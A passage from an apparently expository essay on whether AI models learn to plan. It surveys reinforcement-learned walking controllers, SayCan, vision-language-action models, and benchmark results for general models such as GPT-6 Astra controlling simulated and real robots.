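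The public evidence doesn't establish that acting on computers taught these models to plan, because companies rarely disclose how much of each kind of training a model received. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on learning from text, reinforcement learning and alignment, without giving proportions. Valmeekam and colleagues could only speculate about how OpenAI had trained o1. Corrêa and colleagues say the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 was likely due to training for reasoning, which is reasonable but unconfirmed.

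Several things could explain a given model's results on PlanBench. The model may be larger, or its training text may contain more planning problems, including ones that people or other models have worked through in writing. It may have learned by reward on questions with checkable answers, where outside feedback comes only after the answer is complete. Or it may have learned by reward while using tools. Only this last kind of training is close to the way animals act and get feedback from the world, and the PlanBench results don't require it, since a model can write a plan for stacking blocks without seeing the blocks move.

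Separating the effects of these kinds of training would require training four copies of one large model differently. The first would get only more text, the second would get worked reasoning to imitate, the third would get reward for its answers, and the fourth would get reward for episodes in which it used tools. All four would then be tested on kinds of planning problems that were not in their training. Belcamino and colleagues ran part of this experiment, but their model was so small that every version scored zero.

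## 2022–2026: models that control robots

The coding agents had no body, but they got feedback and faced delayed consequences and changing goals. Their files did not change while they thought. A legged robot has a body and constant feedback, but it falls over if it takes a second to decide what to do. Engineers have taught such robots to walk very well with almost no planning.

### Walking by reward

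Since about 2019, engineers have increasingly trained walking controllers by reinforcement learning in simulation instead of designing them by hand. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained one for ANYmal, a dog-sized four-legged robot, then ran it on the real machine. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a controller for flat ground in under four minutes by simulating thousands of robots at once.

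A typical controller is a small neural network that runs about 50 times a second. It receives the joint angles, the tilt of the body, its own last output and a commanded speed, and returns a target angle for each joint. A simple feedback controller then pushes each joint towards its target. Most of the reward is for matching the commanded speed, and a common formula is

exp(−(*w* − *v*)² / 0.25),

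where *w* is the commanded speed and *v* the actual speed, in metres per second. If the command is 1, a robot moving at 0.9 earns 0.96 and one moving at 0.5 earns 0.37. Other terms penalise falls and jerky movements. Engineers also vary the friction and the robot's weight during training, so that the controller can cope with the differences between the simulator and the real machine.

The rewards arrive within a fraction of a second of the movements that earn them, so training does little to encourage the network to compare possible futures. The network also has no time to compare them, because its next decision is due 20 milliseconds later. The learned policy is mostly reactive, much like the hand-wired modules of Brooks's Genghis. Some controllers store recent sensor readings and can detect from them that the ground is soft. A walking controller could in principle form a plan internally,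 as the Sokoban network did, but its task doesn't require it to look beyond the next few steps. A person with a joystick, or another program, decides where the robot should go.

### Language models that choose among skills

In April 2022, Google researchers used a language model to decide what a robot should do next, in a system called SayCan. Understanding Robots, a website that covers robotics research, gives the example of a robot cleaning up a spill. A language model can infer that the robot first needs a rag and that a placemat would be a poor substitute.

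The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description. For each skill, SayCan multiplied two numbers: the probability the language model gave its description as the next step, and an estimate, learned from rewards, of the robot's chance of succeeding from its current position. As an invented example, suppose no sponge is in view. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but the robot's chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. SayCan then adds that step to the text and scores every skill again. The Google team reported that it chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of its test instructions and completed 74%.

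SayCan compares options without predicting what any of them would lead to. It scores each option with two numbers, a language model's estimate of how likely that step is to come next in text and a cached estimate of the robot's chance of success. Any foresight has to come from plans that people have written down. Later systems partly addressed this limitation. Inner Monologue gave the language model text reports of what had happened, and Code as Policies had the model write programs that controlled the robot.

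### Models that output movements

SayCan could only use skills that the robot already had, and producing the movements turned out to be the harder problem. In 2023 Google researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, was the first to be called a vision-language-action model. It divides the range of each movement into 256 steps, so it can write a movement as a short string of whole numbers, the same way it writes words.

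RT-2 kept some of what it had learned from the web. Told to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, though none of its robot demonstrations covered extinction. But its largest version had 55 billion parameters, needed four AI chips outside the robot, and produced only one to three commands a second.

Later models are smaller and faster. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second's worth of movement. One part processes the images and the instruction, and another starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form a smooth movement. A robot that carries out the whole second before looking again runs in open loop for that time. π0's successor, π0.5, was also trained on non-robot data, which helped it cope better with unfamiliar places. Physical Intelligence says π0.7, from April 2026,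 is steerable and has emergent capabilities.

These models learn mainly by behaviour cloning, so their errors can compound. To reduce this problem, Physical Intelligence added reward-based training on real robots in π*0.6, which it announced in November 2025. The robot attempts a task, and a person takes over when it goes wrong. A second network learns to estimate how close each moment is to success. The policy then trains on all the recordings, with each action labelled as better or worse than expected. When the policy controls the robot, it receives the "better" label as an input so that it produces that kind of action. The company reported that the robot could make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. This training gives the robot practice in the situations its own mistakes lead to. But the success estimates are used only during training, so they improve the robot's habits without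 giving it a way to compare options as it works.

Other researchers train models to predict future camera images as well as movements, which gives the models something closer to a world model. DreamZero generates a video and the matching actions together, but predicting only the future it is about to produce isn't planning. Cosmos Policy also predicts how good a future would be, so it could compare several movements before acting and choose the one with the best predicted outcome. Predicting images has not yet shown a clear advantage in the available comparisons. In one test of ten single-arm tasks, DreamZero succeeded in 17 of 50 trials and π0.5 in 18.

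### Did robot data improve planning or only dexterity?

A vision-language-action model starts as a language model, so its good decisions might come entirely from its training on text. Pete Florence, chief executive of the robotics company Generalist, told Understanding Robots that people in the field had worried about this. He said that his company's GEN-1.5 model, announced in August 2026, was "washing away" the worry and getting real generalisation from physical data.

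Generalist claims that its model GEN-1.5 can learn a task from a single demonstration. In one of the company's own examples, GEN-1.5 had to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, and it removed the paper without being told to. The next day an independent evaluator, Robocurve, found that Anthropic's general language model Claude Opus 5 could also put a block in a covered bowl by controlling a robot directly. It took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model. In this case the robot data seem to have contributed speed, though one task isn't enough to be sure. GEN-1.5 also combines language-model training with physical data, so we can't tell which of the two its successes came from.

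General models had done much worse not long before. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, tested several companies' language models on a range of robots, most of them simulated. When the models had to specify a robot arm's movements themselves, they completed 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. A specialised model, MolmoAct, scored 86% on the benchmark the tasks came from, according to Understanding Robots. None of the language models could get a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

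The models did much better when they supervised a pretrained policy, but the combination still did worse overall than the policy alone. The strongest models helped only on tasks that the policy couldn't do by itself. Berman and colleagues also tested navigation with a four-legged robot whose walking controller accepted speed commands. The models still failed at tasks that required a stable memory of places or a long plan without feedback. On the simple control problems, models of different generations did about equally well on the first try, but the newer ones improved more on later tries, so better use of feedback explains much of the progress there.

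Different software can greatly change such results. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a general agent reached 88.2% on the same family of kitchen tasks after one round of human feedback. The paper attributes this to tasks "dominated by deliberative, task-level planning", where the main difficulty is working out what to do.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, Astra received three camera images and the positions of both arms, and named a target position for one or both grippers. Conventional geometric software, with no learned components, then calculated how to move the joints. Each attempt ended when the task was done or a budget ran out, and allowed at most 100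 calls to the model.

Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials and ranked above all 40 robot-trained policies on the public leaderboard. The best of these, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.34%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.88% with the same software, so Astra's lead can't be due to the software.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% | 2.75% |
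| Generalisation | 30.50% | 10.95% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 1.67% |
| Long-horizon | 8.25% | 19.50% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 0% |

Astra arranged number tiles to form the largest number in 60% of trials, while no robot-trained policy exceeded 5%. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of trials, against 78.7% for the best policy, and in one trial it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. It never succeeded at noughts and crosses, while the policy OpenWAM succeeded in 58.7% of trials. Astra can surely play the game, so it probably failed at placing the pieces.

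The comparison wasn't entirely even. Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the robot-trained policies did not, and it ran the benchmark only once. The average weights each type of task equally, so the lead depends heavily on the open-ended tasks.

Astra had no robot fine-tuning for this test, but its earlier training may have included robot data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone, which probably include robot manuals, simulator code and published logs. Outside researchers have described Astra as having no robot-specific training, but they did not see how OpenAI trained it, and OpenAI employs roboticists. The result is strong evidence that a general model can outperform specialised policies on tasks it wasn't tuned for, but weak evidence that training on text was enough.

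OpenAI's GPT-5 could already write long, valid plans for moving blocks, but its successor GPT-5.5 scored close to zero when it had to move real shapes in a simulated space. Understanding Robots links Astra's success where GPT-5.5 had failed to its much better spatial reasoning, which OpenAI had demonstrated with 3D models of a house and a car transmission. On this reading, the earlier models could already plan, and Astra added a good enough idea of where things were.

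### Familiar movements and unfamiliar combinations

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested more directly what robot data contribute. It compared Astra with π0.5 on 15 simulated household tasks, five of each kind below. In a third condition, π0.5 proposed movements and Astra accepted, corrected or replaced them. Each figure comes from 25 trials.

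| Kind of task | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra reviewing π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills that π0.5 trained on | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| Combinations that π0.5 trained on | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| Combinations new to π0.5 | 4% | 56% | 36% |

The robot-trained policy was better at the movements it had practised, and the general model was far better at combining movements for a new purpose. Each row covers different tasks, so Astra's 56% doesn't mean that new combinations were easier for it than old ones. Results within a row can be compared, and on the new combinations Astra did worse with π0.5's help than without it.

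Several models show this pattern. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, tested Astra and three other general models on a different benchmark, RoboColiseum. Three of the four beat every listed robot-trained policy at following instructions and spatial reasoning. But all four did worse than every listed policy at general manipulation, scoring 0.39 to 0.47 against the policies' 0.63 to 0.66. Huang and colleagues think most of these failures came from not understanding how an object can be held or used.

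Training by reward shows its clearest advantage in dexterity. The Galbot Team tested how steadily a simulated robot hand could rotate a block. A controller trained by reward for that task kept the block close to its target angle 63.5% of the time, while Astra did so 4.4% of the time. Neither dropped it. Astra could hold the block still, but it didn't lift and reposition some fingers while the others kept their grip. The reward-trained controller needed no language or general plan to rotate the block.

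Navigation lies between planning and dexterity, because the software handles the steps and the model decides only where to go. In the Galbot tests, Astra saw one camera image at a time and had no map. It reached the goal in 92% of trials on one set of written route instructions and 78% on another, beating several policies trained for navigation. When given only the name of an object to find, it succeeded in 82% of trials in one set of buildings and 56% in another, but scored only 44% and 22% on a measure that penalises detours. Following a described route means recognising one landmark after another. Searching efficiently requires keeping track of where one has looked and choosing where to look next, which Astra did much less well.

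### Planning for an unfamiliar body

Some of Astra's failures seem to occur because text leaves gaps in what a system knows about its own actions. In the mahjong-based RoboDojo task make_kong, the robot has to add a tile to a row. Astra picked the matching tile but then failed the task in every trial. According to *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), one arm can't turn the tile far enough and still set it down, so the robot has to pass the tile to its other arm. Astra wasn't told this and never made the handover on its own.

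When Wang and colleagues showed the model a successful example, it copied the handover and then knocked over the row of tiles. Their best version of the system still did badly on 21 tasks, and in eight of those its plan didn't suit the arm. A policy trained on robot demonstrations doesn't have this difficulty on tasks it has practised, because the people who recorded the demonstrations had already found movements the arm could make.

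Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, tested the same weakness with tasks that are easy to understand but require the model to foresee what a movement will do, such as turning and shifting an object at the same time. When given no examples, Astra succeeded in 11.1% of them.

Yet general models can work out some of the effects of their movements as they go. Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on eight simple pick-up scenes that it could already solve. It still succeeded in six when they mirrored the camera images, and in four when they reversed the directions of its commands. In one successful trial, Astra noted that it had got forwards and backwards the wrong way round. By contrast, Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's fly kept circling when it saw its own turns reversed. Eight scenes are too few to compare the conditions, and Astra may sometimes have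 succeeded by repeated attempts rather than by understanding the reversal.

*Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026) describes a simpler case, in which GPT-5.1 controlled a real wheeled robot with a camera. The robot drove forwards until a toy penguin on its left went out of view. GPT-5.1 inferred that the penguin must now be further to the left, and turned that way. When told to knock the penguin over, GPT-5.1 drove the robot into it, backed away to look, saw that it was still standing and hit it again. The robot touched the penguin in four of five trials and knocked it over in two. Spinelli and Martins take this as a challenge to the view that such understanding requires a body, because they describe GPT-5.1 as trained only on text and images. That description leaves out its training by reward, but the model had never driven this robot. It could predict how driving forwards would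 change the view, as a forward model does, although it had not learned this from moving.

### What feedback is worth

Zhang and colleagues had found that Astra was weak at precise tasks. Wang and colleagues suspected that the harness was part of the reason, and changed it one step at a time. They scored each version on the same 111 attempts, which covered all 42 RoboDojo tasks, and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks.

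| Change, added to those above it | Score out of 100 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 29.7 | Not reported |
| Keep every image from the attempt | 34.7 | $3.76 |
| Stop each motion after 0.8 seconds and look again | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| Report what the grippers feel | 39.8 | $5.51 |
| Add estimated distances to the images | 42.4 | $7.74 |
| Let the model run code, with no limit on calls | 50.3 | $12.53 |

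The official harness discarded all but the last two sets of images, so Astra couldn't look back at an object that its arm now hid. Wang and colleagues kept all the images and also moved the model to a different program for holding the conversation. The score rose by 5 points, which they credit to the two changes together, since the move alone didn't help.

The motion software sometimes produced a wild swing of the arm, and in the official harness the whole swing ran before Astra saw anything. Stopping early gave Astra fresh images after at most 0.8 seconds. The overall score rose by only 3.3 points, but the score on precision tasks rose from 9.4 to 25.0, about the same as DM0.5's 24.8 on the full benchmark. So a good part of Astra's apparent clumsiness came from moving too long without new images.

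More thinking didn't have the same effect. At the same stage, Astra scored 33.3 with brief thinking, 38.0 at the medium setting and 37.4 at the longest, although the longest setting did help on memory tasks. The Sokoban network gained from extra time because it had full information about the board and the exact effect of each push. When a robot's estimate of the cup's position is uncertain, another look helps more than extra thinking.

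The last step brought the biggest jump, and the code that Astra wrote was nearly all geometry. To put tubes in a rack, Astra picked out points on a tube in a camera image, calculated where the lines of sight met the table, and sent the gripper there. Later it used two cameras to locate the holes in the rack. The code calculated where things were, which a planner needs to know, but it didn't search for a sequence of moves. This step also removed the limit of 100 calls, so the gain isn't due to the code alone. Long tasks benefited most.

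The final system succeeded fully in 43.3% of attempts, compared with 22.5% for the official harness on the full benchmark. Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance. Because the gains came without any change to Astra's network, its first scores on RoboDojo understated what it could do.

### Thinking while the world stands still

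In nearly all these tests, the simulator stopped while the model was thinking. These pauses were long when the Galbot Team had Astra control a simulated humanoid's walk in detail, which required 1,625 mutually consistent numbers for each half-second of motion. In Astra's best attempt, the humanoid stayed upright for 30 seconds and got 2.6 metres closer to a goal about 9 metres away. That attempt took 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. A learned motion generator on the same course needed about 0.08 seconds per call and reached the goal in 13 seconds.

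Pausing the simulation hides this delay. In 40 seconds, a conveyor belt moving at 10 centimetres a second carries an object 4 metres. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot directly in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, while current models make 0.2 to 0.4 even without extended reasoning. They also paused their simulator, and present their results as an upper bound. The delay matters much less for an arm bolted to a table, since a plate on a counter stays where it is.

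In the essay *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026), a professor at MIT, suspects that these limits can be overcome. He compares the robot to other tools a language model can use, such as a calculator or a web browser. For now, a practical arrangement is for a fast policy to move the robot while a slow model supervises, as SayCan did with simpler parts. When the Galbot Team tried this on ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded in 26% of trials on its own and in 48% when it supervised π0.5, which supplied 86% of the movement. Supervising 50 trials still took hundreds of millions of tokens.

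Mistakes on real hardware can cause physical damage, a risk that none of the simulated tests had. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra could reliably pick up and place objects with a real arm, but without examples it succeeded in only 40% of trials overall and failed some tasks every time. Some of its failures involved unsafe grips. Zhang and colleagues tried to run the official real-robot version of RoboDojo but had to stop because Astra repeatedly commanded movements that were unsafe or physically unreasonable. Some of these movements damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt.
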